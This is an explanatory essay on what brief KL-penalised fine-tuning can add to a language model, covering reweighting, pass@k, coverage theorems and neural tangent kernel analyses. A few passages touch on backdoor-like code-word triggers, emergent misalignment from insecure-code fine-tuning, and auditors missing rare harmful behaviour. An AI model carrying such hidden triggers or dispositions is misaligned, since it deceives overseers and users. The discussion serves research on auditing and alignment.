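# What brief, KL-penalised fine-tuning can and cannot add to a language model

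## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text, which is by far the longest stage. Shorter stages, known as fine-tuning or post-training, then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Many of these later stages include a penalty for moving the model's probabilities away from their starting values. Researchers disagree about whether such training only makes some of the model's existing behaviours more frequent or can also add behaviours and internal features that the model lacked.

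Suppose a base model, meaning a language model that has only been pre-trained, solves a certain mathematics problem about once in a thousand tries. After a short course of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, it solves the problem seven times in ten. What did the training add? It may only have made correct solutions more frequent, since the base model could already write one. Or the rare early success may have been a lucky guess, and the later successes may rest on a method the base model didn't have. We can't tell from the success rates alone which explanation is right.

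### The stages of training

Pre-training adjusts a language model's weights so that it predicts the next token of existing text. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document, bad solutions as readily as good ones. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example responses and train the model to reproduce them. The computation is much the same as in pre-training, but the set of texts is narrower. The examples may come from people, a stronger model or a search program. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, stress that what SFT can teach depends more on the source of the examples than on the fact that SFT works by imitation.

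Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgements about which of two responses is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The model under training then writes responses, called rollouts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares the final number with the known answer or runs the code against tests. Both methods are usually on-policy, which means the model learns only from responses it has just sampled. In the case above, with 16 rollouts per update on that one problem, the first correct solution would appear after about 60 updates on average. Until then every rollout scores zero, so the scores don't distinguish between better and worse attempts.

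How brief these stages are depends on whether we count updates (steps), examples or rollouts, or the share of total computation. A stage that used 5% as much computation as a very large pre-training run would be brief as a share but still involve a great deal of training. The distinction can matter because a claim about the first 50 steps may not hold after 2,000 more. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on mathematics and found that about 86% of the internal strengthening they tracked was complete within 50 steps. When they restarted from the apparent plateau and ran 2,000 more steps, the share of problems the model answered correctly, regardless of formatting, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

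### The penalty for drifting

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the reference model, the fixed model that serves as the point of comparison, gives to a response y, and q(y) for the trained model's probability. Then

KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(y) ln [ q(y) / p₀(y) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and training moves it to 90% "yes". The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If nothing changes it is zero.

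For the mathematics problem, moving from 0.1% to 70% correct requires a KL divergence of at least 0.7 ln(0.7/0.001) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.999), or about 4.2 nats. This minimum is reached when training leaves the proportions among the right solutions, and among the wrong ones, unchanged. The order of the two models in the formula also matters. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, this direction heavily penalises putting probability where the reference model put little, which training must do to make a rare solution common.

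Training with a KL penalty then maximises

expected reward − β · KL(q ‖ p₀),

where β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of a nat. Let a right answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0. At β = 0.1 the move to 70% correct yields 0.70 − 0.42 = 0.28, far better than the 0.001 the model earns by staying put. At β = 0.5 the penalty comes to 2.1 and the move isn't worth making. The distribution that strikes the best balance multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Developers use the penalty because a model that chases reward freely can degenerate into repeated text, sudden changes of language or outright nonsense.

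In this debate, "constrained" means a small divergence from a reference model, measured in nats. To interpret a figure in nats, readers need to know whether it covers a whole response or a single token, and which reference model was used. Over a solution of 500 tokens, 4.2 nats is less than 0.01 per token, so a drift that looks negligible per token can turn a rare solution into the usual one. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the model after instruction tuning. A tight penalty at that stage limits the distance from the instruction-tuned model but does not show how far that model had already moved from the pre-trained one. Lambert also describes evidence that on-policy training favours solutions near the starting model even without a penalty.

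### Counting what a model can do

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% with one try, 6% with 64, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. The trained model, at p = 0.7, exceeds 99% with four tries. The gain from training is therefore about 70 percentage points at k = 1 and almost zero at k = 5,000.

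Du and colleagues report a real, milder case. They picked 29 school-level word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the model from before reinforcement learning 64 times on each problem. On average, it solved 23.5% of the problems in one try, 60% within four tries and 91% within sixteen, and it solved all 29 within 64. The formula with p = 0.235 predicts 99% at sixteen tries. The measured figure is lower because the model's success rate varied between problems, and those it rarely solved were more likely to remain unsolved after sixteen tries.

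Another weakness of pass@k is that it normally checks only the final answer. A model that guesses correctly one time in a hundred therefore reaches 47% at k = 64 without a method for solving the problem. This makes success at large k weaker evidence of a usable method than success at small k.

### Features

Researchers can look for novelty in a model's behaviour or inside the model, in its activations, the long list of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Many researchers analyse activations in terms of features, which are properties of the text that the model represents, each often as a fixed direction in activation space. The further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Du and colleagues found one direction in a late layer of their model that is active at arithmetic operators, such as plus and times signs, and another that marks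 the boundary between paragraphs or steps of a solution. Reinforcement learning strengthened both.

They looked for features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. They trained a single dictionary on the base model and all its later versions, so that each entry means the same direction throughout. A feature new to the trained model would then appear as an entry that stays at zero in the base model and becomes active later. Whether a feature counts as new still depends on the dictionary, since a different one would divide the same activations differently. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also identifies a middle case, in which pre-trained features are refined rather than simply reused or supplemented with new ones. Features stay fixed by definition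 only in the kernel regime, where a network behaves like its first-order approximation.

### Three senses of "new"

With these tools one can pull apart three claims that the word "new" tends to run together.

- The trained model gives an output that the base model practically never gives in ordinary use.
- A behaviour has become reachable: no realistic amount of sampling or search would have got it from the base model, and now it would.
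- The trained model represents some property internally that the base model did not represent.

The solution to the mathematics problem is a new output for someone who samples the model only once or twice, but anyone willing to draw 5,000 samples could already have reached it before fine-tuning. We can't tell from this case whether fine-tuning added new features.

The answer also depends on how finely we divide behaviour. Any particular page of text is so improbable that nearly everything a model writes is new word for word. The claims are therefore only interesting for classes of outputs, such as "solves this problem" or "solves it by induction". Training may raise the probability of the first without changing that of the second.

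Training can give a model new behaviour without new features, or a new feature that rarely affects its behaviour. For example, a base model might have one feature that tracks arithmetic slips and another that is active when a writer withdraws a statement, with nothing connecting the two. Training that links them could produce a model that detects and corrects its own slips, which the base model never did, using features it already had. Training might also add a feature for a rare code word, connected to an instruction to behave differently when the word appears. The model's behaviour would then be unchanged on every prompt without the word.

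### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu define elicitation and capability creation in terms of reachability. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so if only behaviours with zero probability counted as out of reach, no behaviour could ever be new. Li and Liu instead use accessible support, the behaviours a model can produce in practice within a finite budget. Elicitation is training that makes behaviours within the accessible support more reliable, and capability creation is training that brings in behaviours from outside it. This distinction does not match the one between SFT and reinforcement learning, since SFT on a stronger model's solutions may create a capability, and reinforcement learning under a tight penalty may only elicit one.

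Li and Liu's budget covers search as well as sampling, so a behaviour may fit within it even if sampling alone would almost never produce that behaviour. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the base model gets each right one time in ten. A complete proof then appears once in ten billion samples. But a search that can check each step and keep the correct ones needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all. Li and Liu describe such behaviours as lying behind barriers, as distinct from those that are merely rare.

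They also count optimisation among the budgets. If the training run itself counts as a way of producing a behaviour, then any behaviour it reaches was already accessible, and creation becomes impossible by definition. The distinction is useful only when one fixes the amount of sampling and search to use on the untrained model and uses the same amount on the trained one.

The same result can support opposite conclusions if the sampling budget is not stated. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a target output that a small base model produced about 0.5% of the time. Training with sparse rewards failed, but dense rewards, which give the model credit along the way, raised the rate to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning merely selects among existing behaviours. With a budget of 16 samples,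 the base model would have only an 8% chance of producing the target at least once, so it seems fair to call the result creation. That chance rises to 99% with 1,000 samples, which makes the result elicitation. On either budget, the failure under sparse rewards shows that training can miss a behaviour that sampling can find. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar dependence for reinforcement learning on factual questions. The trained models recall substantially more than the untrained ones at up to 64 samples per question, and the gap narrows as the number approaches 256.

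### The two positions

One side holds that reinforcement learning "sharpens" and "does not expand", in the words of a heading in *What Broke & Why* (2026). On this view, the model becomes more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve and gains essentially no others. The other side holds that training can bring in solutions the base model would not have found. *KARL* (2026) and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) both argue for this using evidence from agents, which are models that act over many steps. The trained agents stay ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grows. Both sides rely heavily on pass@k curves, but there is disagreement about how to read them. Du and colleagues take a position between the two. They argue that short training mainly elicits abilities the model already has, while sustained training can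 add a modest gain in reasoning if the model has room to improve.

The answer matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because the same question applies to dispositions as to skills. *Selective Generalization* cites the finding that fine-tuning a model only on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, far outside programming. It reports that a simple KL penalty on alignment data limited such side effects better than more sophisticated methods. The insecure-code training may have created the harmful disposition, or it may have made common a disposition that the base model already showed at a low rate. The question also matters for dispositions that developers want, because if fine-tuning can only amplify, then honesty or caution has to be present in some form by the end of pre-training.

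The question also bears on how much can be inferred about a trained model from its base model's behaviour. If short, penalised training only elicits, then thorough sampling of the base model should reveal at least traces of what the trained model will do, though this can take a very large number of samples. An auditor who draws 1,000 responses and sees no instance of a harmful behaviour can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its rate is below about 0.3%. Training raised the success rate on the mathematics problem from a third of that level to 70%.

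## Theory from the training objective: what a KL penalty allows

If training could give a model any distribution over responses, the penalised objective would have a short, exact solution. We can use it to calculate how common a rare behaviour would become at a given β if training worked perfectly. Much of the argument that penalised training only reweights existing behaviour relies on this solution.

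### The best distribution under a penalty

Take a single prompt, and let r(y) be the reward for response y. The task is to choose probabilities q(y), adding up to 1, that maximise

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln [ q(y) / p₀(y) ].

At the best choice, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so an extra sliver must be worth the same on every response. Differentiating with respect to q(y) gives its worth as

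r(y) − β ln [ q(y) / p₀(y) ] − β,

which must equal some constant c for all y. (Li and Liu reach the same condition with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual tool for maximising under a constraint.) Solving for q(y) gives p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) times a factor that contains only c and β. That factor is the same for every response and merely makes the probabilities add up to 1. So

q*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

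The result depends only on the ratio of reward to β. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is also given.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability times the weight of the evidence gives a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence in favour of response y, and q* as the posterior. For example, if β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, q* is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. The paper also shows that maximising the penalised objective amounts to minimising KL(q ‖ q*), the distance to this posterior. Without the penalty, the best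 distribution would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward measured quality perfectly.

On the Bayesian reading, training can't raise the probability of a response whose prior is zero, and it needs strong evidence to raise one whose prior is tiny. But Korbak and colleagues point out that a network may not be able to represent the posterior. They also concede that their account doesn't yet explain why reward in RLHF runs grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

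A further result concerns what happens when developers change β. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that the optima at different values of β are all geometric mixtures of the reference model and any one aligned model. If q is the optimum at β, then the optimum at β/λ is proportional to

p₀(y)^(1−λ) · q(y)^λ.

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model and λ = 1 the aligned one, while a λ above 1 corresponds to a weaker penalty. The optimal models therefore all lie on a single curve that starts at the reference model, and weakening the penalty only moves the optimum further along it.

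Computing this mixture over whole responses is intractable, so Liu and colleagues approximate it by taking a weighted average of the two models' scores at each token. They tested a mixture built from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with a prompt asking how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the output contained instructions, at λ = 1 it was strong advice against the idea, and at λ = 10 it was a condemnation that had begun to lose coherence. They report that such mixtures behave very much like models retrained at the corresponding β. This is some evidence that real training produces roughly the model the formula predicts, although their tasks, such as summarisation and dialogue, don't involve making very rare successes common.

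### How far a rare behaviour can rise

Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The optimum then multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A base success rate of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, becomes odds of about 222 to 1, a success rate of 99.6%. The mathematics problem that the base model solved once in a thousand tries would reach about 96%. A success rate of one in a million becomes about 2.2%, and one of 10⁻¹² becomes about 2 in 100 million, which is still too low for most purposes.

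The difference arises because rarer events take more KL divergence to make certain. Making an event of base probability p certain takes a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p), which is reached by making each response that counts as the event 1/p times as probable. For the success rates of 1%, one in a million and 10⁻¹², that minimum is 4.6, 13.8 and 27.6 nats. Since no policy can gain more than 1 in reward, at β = 0.1 the penalty for a drift of more than 10 nats always exceeds the gain in reward.

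That ceiling changes quickly with β. At β = 0.03, a reward of 1 offsets a KL divergence of 33 nats, and the probability of the event with a base rate of 10⁻¹² rises to 99.7%. The switch comes at roughly β = 1/ln(1/p), where p is the base rate. Above that value the optimal policy almost never produces the behaviour, and below it the policy almost always does. Li and Liu give this switch as a reason why reward training can produce changes that look sudden. A KL penalty therefore rules out very little by itself, because the reward needed to make a behaviour common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

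Best-of-n sampling, which involves no training at all, gives a sense of how much a nat buys. One draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If no two responses tie, a response that beats a fraction u of the reference model's output becomes n·u^(n−1) times as probable. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the responses that win gives a KL divergence of

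ln n − (n − 1)/n,

and ties can only lower it. For n = 256 the figure is about 4.5 nats. So a trained model that has drifted by 4.5 nats per response has moved no further than a user would by keeping the best of 256 samples. A drift of 10 nats corresponds to the best of about 60,000. The comparison is one of distance only, since a trained model may spend part of its drift on changes that bring no reward, such as a new tone or layout.

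### Finding the behaviour in the first place

The derivation of q* assumes that training can find the rewarded responses, but reinforcement learning has to find them by sampling. If the model succeeds once in a million tries, 100,000 rollouts have only about a 10% chance of containing even one success. Without a success, the rewards provide no signal to move the model towards the optimum, however weak the penalty.

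| Base success rate | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.03 | Cost of certainty | Chance of at least one success in 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | over 99.99% | 4.6 nats | practically certain |
| 1 in 10⁶ | 2.2% | over 99.99% | 13.8 nats | about 10% |
| 1 in 10¹² | 2 in 100 million | 99.7% | 27.6 nats | 1 in 10 million |

A smaller β loosens only the KL limit, and drawing more rollouts loosens only the sampling limit. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the sampling limit because developers supply the successful responses themselves.

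*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports an example of the sampling limit in practice. The experimenters rewarded models only for producing a particular quotation, and estimated each model's probability of doing so from 10,000 samples. The starting probability strongly affected whether training worked. Models that gave the quotation no appreciable probability failed to learn it at all, including an unmodified Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters.

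### Theorems about coverage

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is one of several recent papers that define coverage mathematically. It takes a target distribution that does well on some task and measures how often a response drawn from it is at least N times more probable under the target than under the pre-trained model. The paper proves that best-of-N sampling succeeds if and only if this happens rarely. Average next-token loss, the usual measure of pre-training, can fail to detect poor coverage. In the paper's experiments on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data kept falling as pre-training went on, while coverage sometimes got worse. A base model that predicts text better may therefore be a poorer starting point for reinforcement learning, because the average loss depends little on the rare responses that later training relies on.

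Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower bound for the KL-penalised objective itself. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each response has a list of d fixed features, and training may only multiply the reference probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of those features, divided by β. The weights and each list of features have length at most 1.
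- The optimum q* is among the distributions that training can reach this way, and the rewards of any two responses differ by at most 1.
- The learner can discover features only by sampling, either from the reference model or from any other model in the class. It can ask for the reward of whatever it has sampled.
- No response is more than C times as probable under q* as under the reference model.

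Any algorithm that reliably gets close to the optimum on every problem of this kind must either request at least one-eighth as many rewards as there are possible responses, or draw at least a constant times min(exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C) samples.

The proof uses a problem with one prompt and one good response, which the learner has to find. The learner can try different weights until it finds a model that produces the response, which takes a number of guesses exponential in d. Or it can sample from the reference model until the response appears, which takes about C draws. This is a worst case, so the theorem shows that some problems are this hard, but not how many real ones are. The bound is also small when the penalty is strong. With β = 0.1 and a thousand features, it can't exceed about 150 samples, up to the constant. With β = 0.03 and 37,000 features, it can reach 17 million. Coverage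 becomes a serious constraint when developers weaken the penalty enough that very rare responses are worth learning to produce.

Foster and colleagues call this a limit on computation. Earlier work had shown that if an algorithm deliberately seeks out informative responses, the number of reward labels it needs doesn't depend on coverage. The difficulty is generating the right responses to label. Foster and colleagues' own algorithm needs few labels, and its running time matches the coverage bound up to polynomial factors. They also show that, under further assumptions, exploring token by token requires coverage only of each next token, which is a much milder requirement than coverage of whole responses.

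*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a similar barrier without any KL penalty, so this barrier must come from sampling. The theorem assumes that the model's features are frozen, that each prompt has exactly one correct response, and that some setting of the weights ranks every correct next token above its rivals by a fixed margin. If the base model gives the correct response a probability α, the number of reward queries needed for training grows with 1/α. On prompts where the base model does no better than random guessing among k tokens at each of N positions, rewards for the final answer may require on the order of k^N queries. Rewards for each correct token reduce this to roughly N times k. The same arithmetic applies to the ten-step proof that only a step-by-step search could find.

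Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 competition mathematics problems. The post-trained model had higher success probabilities across most of the difficulty range, but both models had an estimated probability of zero on the hardest problems. That fits their theorem, though an estimate from a finite number of samples can't distinguish zero from a very small probability. Their proposed remedy also makes the strong assumption that a checker can determine, after every token, whether the response so far matches the one correct answer.

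*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses "sharpening" more narrowly than the wider debate does, to mean training that moves a model towards the responses that the model itself rates most highly, with no outside feedback. In the simplest version, the reward is the logarithm of the base model's own probability, so the optimal distribution is proportional to p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Suppose only two responses are possible, a right one at 1% and a wrong one at 99%. At β = 1, sharpening squares the probabilities and leaves the right response at about 0.01%. With a reward from a program that checks the answer, and β = 0.1, the right response rises to 99.6%. RLVR can therefore promote an answer that is unlikely under the base model, which sharpening in the strict sense can't do.

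Sharpening still helps when more likely responses also tend to be better. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per question from each of seven models on six tasks and kept the response to which the model gave the highest probability. This often beat the usual method of choosing the most probable token at each step. They also prove that supervised fine-tuning on responses selected this way can sharpen a model when the base model has enough coverage, and that reinforcement learning can do so without that coverage if the algorithm explores deliberately.

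### Li and Liu's free-energy argument

Li and Liu use the closed-form optimum to argue about what counts as a new capability. In physics, the free energy of a system is its energy minus its temperature times its entropy. If we replace energy with the negative of the reward, temperature with β, and entropy with closeness to the reference model, maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising a free energy. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same scheme if we give each response y the energy −β ln [ p_demo(y) / p₀(y) ], where p_demo is the distribution of the demonstrations. On this account, both methods start from the reference distribution and shift probability towards low-energy responses, and as long as the result stays close to the reference model, the main effect is reweighting.

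They then sort the possible cases into four regimes:

- In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the base model already shows the behaviour under ordinary sampling and the examples cover it well. Training makes it dependable. Much instruction following and format control belongs here.
- In *tail reweighting*, the behaviour is rare but turns up when one draws enough samples. Training can then produce a large benchmark gain without extending what the model can reach.
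- In *barrier-crossing discovery*, success depends on a chain of improbable intermediate steps that ordinary sampling doesn't preserve. Search, rewards for partial progress, or tools have to change how the model generates its attempts.
- In the *unsupported* regime, the base model gives the behaviour no probability, the energy becomes infinite, and training needs new information from outside.

When reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations, this may be because the verifier picked out rare successes that the demonstrations lacked. Li and Liu therefore recommend comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on successes that a verifier or a search has already selected.

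Li and Liu's position paper has no experiments, and its formula supports less of the argument than it may seem to. The same exponential factor applies to a success rate of one in a hundred and to one of 10⁻¹², so the formula doesn't show where the tail ends and a barrier begins. Li and Liu answer the objection that reinforcement learning does create capabilities by crediting the search, interaction or new information that accompanies the reward. But on-policy training changes the distribution it samples from. If partial progress earns some reward, each update makes the next step of a long solution easier to reach, so a training run can act as a kind of search even without a separate search procedure.

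### Does "only reweighting" follow?

A language model gives every string some probability, so strictly speaking nothing falls into the unsupported regime, and every possible result of training is a reweighting of the base distribution. For any distribution q, setting the reward to β ln [ q(y) / p₀(y) ] makes q the optimum. Li and Liu's energy for supervised fine-tuning uses this construction. Even a model that learned Finnish from scratch during fine-tuning would count as a reweighted version of one that knew none. The statement that training reweights the base distribution is therefore true but uninformative unless it specifies by how much.

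A small KL divergence per token can add up to a large one over a whole response. A drift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough to make certain an event that the base model produced once in 22,000 tries. Averaging over prompts can also hide large drift on a few of them. For example, the mean is 0.1 nats per response if 99 prompts show no change and the hundredth shows 10 nats.

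The formula also treats each prompt as a separate problem, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update that raises the success rate on one problem will usually change the model's behaviour on others. A model might learn from problems it sometimes solves and then succeed on harder ones that it would never have solved during training, perhaps by combining skills it previously used separately. The sampling limit for the harder problems doesn't rule this out, because the model never needed to sample solutions to them. Theorems that assume fixed features allow some transfer between prompts, but only through those features.

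Sharing parameters can also limit a model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, proves that an ideal run of this kind ends at the distribution closest to q*, in KL divergence, among those the network can represent. It also considers an argument from information theory that might seem to show that reinforcement learning has nothing to add to training directly on the same data. Sampling from the model creates no new information, and a reward model trained on people's preferences can't contain more about those preferences than the data did.

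In that paper's experiments, however, training on fresh samples worked better than training on a fixed set of preferences. When a summarisation model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained on the fixed set, GPT-4o preferred its summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. The figure rose to 56.1% when the same initial model was trained for the same number of steps on fresh samples, ranked by a reward model that had learned from the same preferences. The paper's favoured explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so the reward model narrows the search to policies that do well by a simple standard. Training may therefore add ability even if it adds no information. In RLVR, the checking program does add information from outside the model.

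The penalty also applies only to the prompts in the training run. On other prompts, nothing in the objective discourages the model from changing, and any restraint comes from how the network generalises. This is a reason to add a separate penalty on alignment data when fine-tuning on a narrow task, as the experiments in *Selective Generalization* did. Some developers omit the penalty altogether, in which case the formula sets no finite limit even on the training prompts.

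Finally, KL divergence compares only outputs. Two networks can give identical probabilities on every prompt but compute them differently, so features can change while the divergence stays at zero. The divergence can also be large when no feature has changed. Suppose a word has a one-in-a-million chance of opening a response. Adding a large constant to that word's score at the first position would make the model begin every response with it. The divergence would be about 13.8 nats, and every internal feature would stay the same.

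## Theory from the parameters: neural tangent kernel analyses and their tests

We can't work out from the closed-form optimum how training on one prompt affects the answer to another. For that, we need to know how the model's outputs depend on its weights. Neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory describes this dependence for small changes to the weights. Some researchers use it to argue that fine-tuning mainly amplifies what pre-training left in the model. Their argument depends on exactly what the theory holds fixed and on whether real fine-tuning stays in the range where the theory is accurate.

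### From a first-order expansion to a kernel

Let f(x; θ) be one number that a network with weights θ computes from an input x, such as its score for a particular next token. Pre-training ends at weights θ₀. For weights near θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) gives how much the output on x changes per unit change in each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights but can be a complicated function of x.

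Now take one gradient step of size η on a training example x′, and let χ be the slope of the loss with respect to the output on x′. The step moves the weights by −ηχ∇f(x′; θ₀). By the expansion above, the output on any other input x then changes by

−ηχ K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

K is the neural tangent kernel. K(x, x′) is large when the outputs on x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same way, so that training on one input also changes the output on the other. If K(x, x′) is zero, a training step on x′ does not change the output on x.

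Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define kernel behaviour by two conditions:

- *Linearisation*: at each step, the output changes by about as much as the first-order expansion predicts.
- *Fixed features*: the gradients stay close to what they were before training.

If both hold, K stays the same throughout training, and every step adds some multiple of K(x, xᵢ) to the output, where xᵢ is the example used in that step. The trained model therefore has the form

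f(x; θ₀) + Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

with one coefficient for each training example. Finding those coefficients is kernel regression, an old and well-understood method. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that a randomly initialised network trains in this way as its width goes to infinity. A pre-trained network is neither random nor infinitely wide, so for fine-tuning the two conditions are an empirical matter.

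A model can satisfy the conditions for a neural tangent kernel analysis and still change its behaviour a great deal. The analysis relies on a first-order approximation, which works best for small changes, but small changes at each token can together make a rare solution common.

### A network with one hidden unit

A very small network shows what the kernel regime does and doesn't rule out. Let f(x) = a(w·x), where x has two coordinates, w holds the input weights and a is the output weight. *Get rich quick* (2024) solves this model exactly. Suppose w starts at (1, 0), so the hidden unit computes only x₁, and the network is trained to output x₁ + x₂. Assume the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, all weights share one learning rate, and training minimises half the squared error in very small steps.

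The gradient with respect to a is w·x, which is the activation of the hidden unit. The gradient with respect to w is ax. If a starts at 1, the three gradient features are x₁, x₁ and x₂, and the linearised model can add any linear combination of them. Raising the second input weight by 1 gives x₁ + x₂ exactly, whereas retraining only the output weight can produce only multiples of x₁.

If a starts at 0, the gradient with respect to w is zero, and the only feature left is x₁. The linearised model can then learn only x₁, however long it trains. In the full network, the first training step raises a, which gives w a nonzero gradient, and the hidden unit begins to respond to x₂. *Get rich quick* shows that a² − |w|² stays at its initial value throughout training, here −1, so the network must end at a = 1 and w = (1, 1). The hidden unit now computes x₁ + x₂, which no part of the network computed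 before.

A third starting point is a = 100 and w = (0.01, 0), where the output is again x₁. Changing the second input weight by 0.01 is enough to learn the target. The kernel changes by only about one part in 100 million, so the network stays in the kernel regime throughout. But the hidden unit, which initially did not respond to x₂, now responds to it as strongly as to x₁. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) makes a similar argument for infinitely wide networks, where one can define features that evolve during training even in the "lazy" regime.

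In the kernel regime, the features that stay fixed are gradients, so training can do more than reweight existing activations. RoBERTa-base, the 125-million-parameter model in most of the experiments below, has only 768 activations per token in its last layer but a gradient with 125 million entries. The gradient features include the last-layer activations, because the gradient with respect to an output weight is the activation it multiplies. The regime does exclude learning in stages, where one change to the weights has to happen before another can begin, as in the run that starts from a = 0.

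### What a short run learns first

In the kernel regime, the error on the training examples can be split into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. With a squared loss, each component shrinks as exp(−μt), where μ is its eigenvalue and t is training time. At t = 5, 0.7% of the error remains in a component with eigenvalue 1, and 95% in one with eigenvalue 0.01. A short run therefore removes most of the error in components with large eigenvalues but little of the error in the others, which would take a longer run to remove.

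*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) builds on this to explain why a few passes over the data are usually enough. It extends the theory to attention-based models that start from pre-trained weights, and links how fast results improve with more data to how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay. On this account, a task is quick to fine-tune when its main patterns already have large eigenvalues at the end of pre-training.

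However, the kernel at the start can be a poor guide even to a short run. Suppose a starts at 0.1 in the small network, with w = (1, 0). The eigenvalue for x₂ is then 0.01, and at t = 5 the linearised model has learned only about 5% of it. The full network has learned more than 95%, because a grows quickly and the gradient with respect to w grows with it. Someone who looked only at the initial gradients would wrongly conclude that the network could not learn x₂ in a run this short.

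### Fourteen classification tasks

Malladi and colleagues gave the first detailed account of kernel behaviour in language-model fine-tuning, with a theorem and tests. They studied classification from a few examples, phrased so that the model fills in a blank. To classify a film review, for instance, the model reads the review followed by "It was" and a blank, and the classifier compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". This phrasing makes classification a special case of the pre-training task.

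The theorem covers "natural" tasks, those for which the slope χ goes to zero on every example as the pre-trained network gets wider. This means that an infinitely wide pre-trained model would already solve such a task perfectly. The theorem also assumes that the outputs stay bounded as the width grows, that fine-tuning can change them, and that the architecture belongs to a broad class that includes transformers. Under these assumptions, both conditions for kernel behaviour hold in the infinite-width limit. Intuitively, a model that can nearly do a task needs only a small adjustment to do it.

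This premise seriously limits the theorem's relevance to what fine-tuning can add. The theorem covers a model that could almost do the task beforehand, and nobody disputes that fine-tuning elicits abilities in that case. It doesn't apply to tasks that the base model can't do.

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class and five random draws of the examples. They also computed the kernel from the pre-trained model's gradients, ran kernel regression with it, and compared its accuracy with that of fine-tuning. On SST-2, a sentiment classification task using sentences from film reviews, kernel regression reached 88.3% with 16 examples per class, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. By their count, kernel regression consistently performed about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning also showed kernel behaviour on 8 of those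 12. By a stricter count in the same paper, kernel regression came within 10% of fine-tuning at both sample sizes on 10 tasks.

The definition of kernel behaviour doesn't say how close "approximately" has to be, so they chose the thresholds by hand:

- The kernel solves a task if it reaches at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance.
- Linearisation holds if the linearised model recovers at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning brings.
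- Fixed features hold if the kernel's entries before and after fine-tuning differ, on average, by a relative distance of less than 2.

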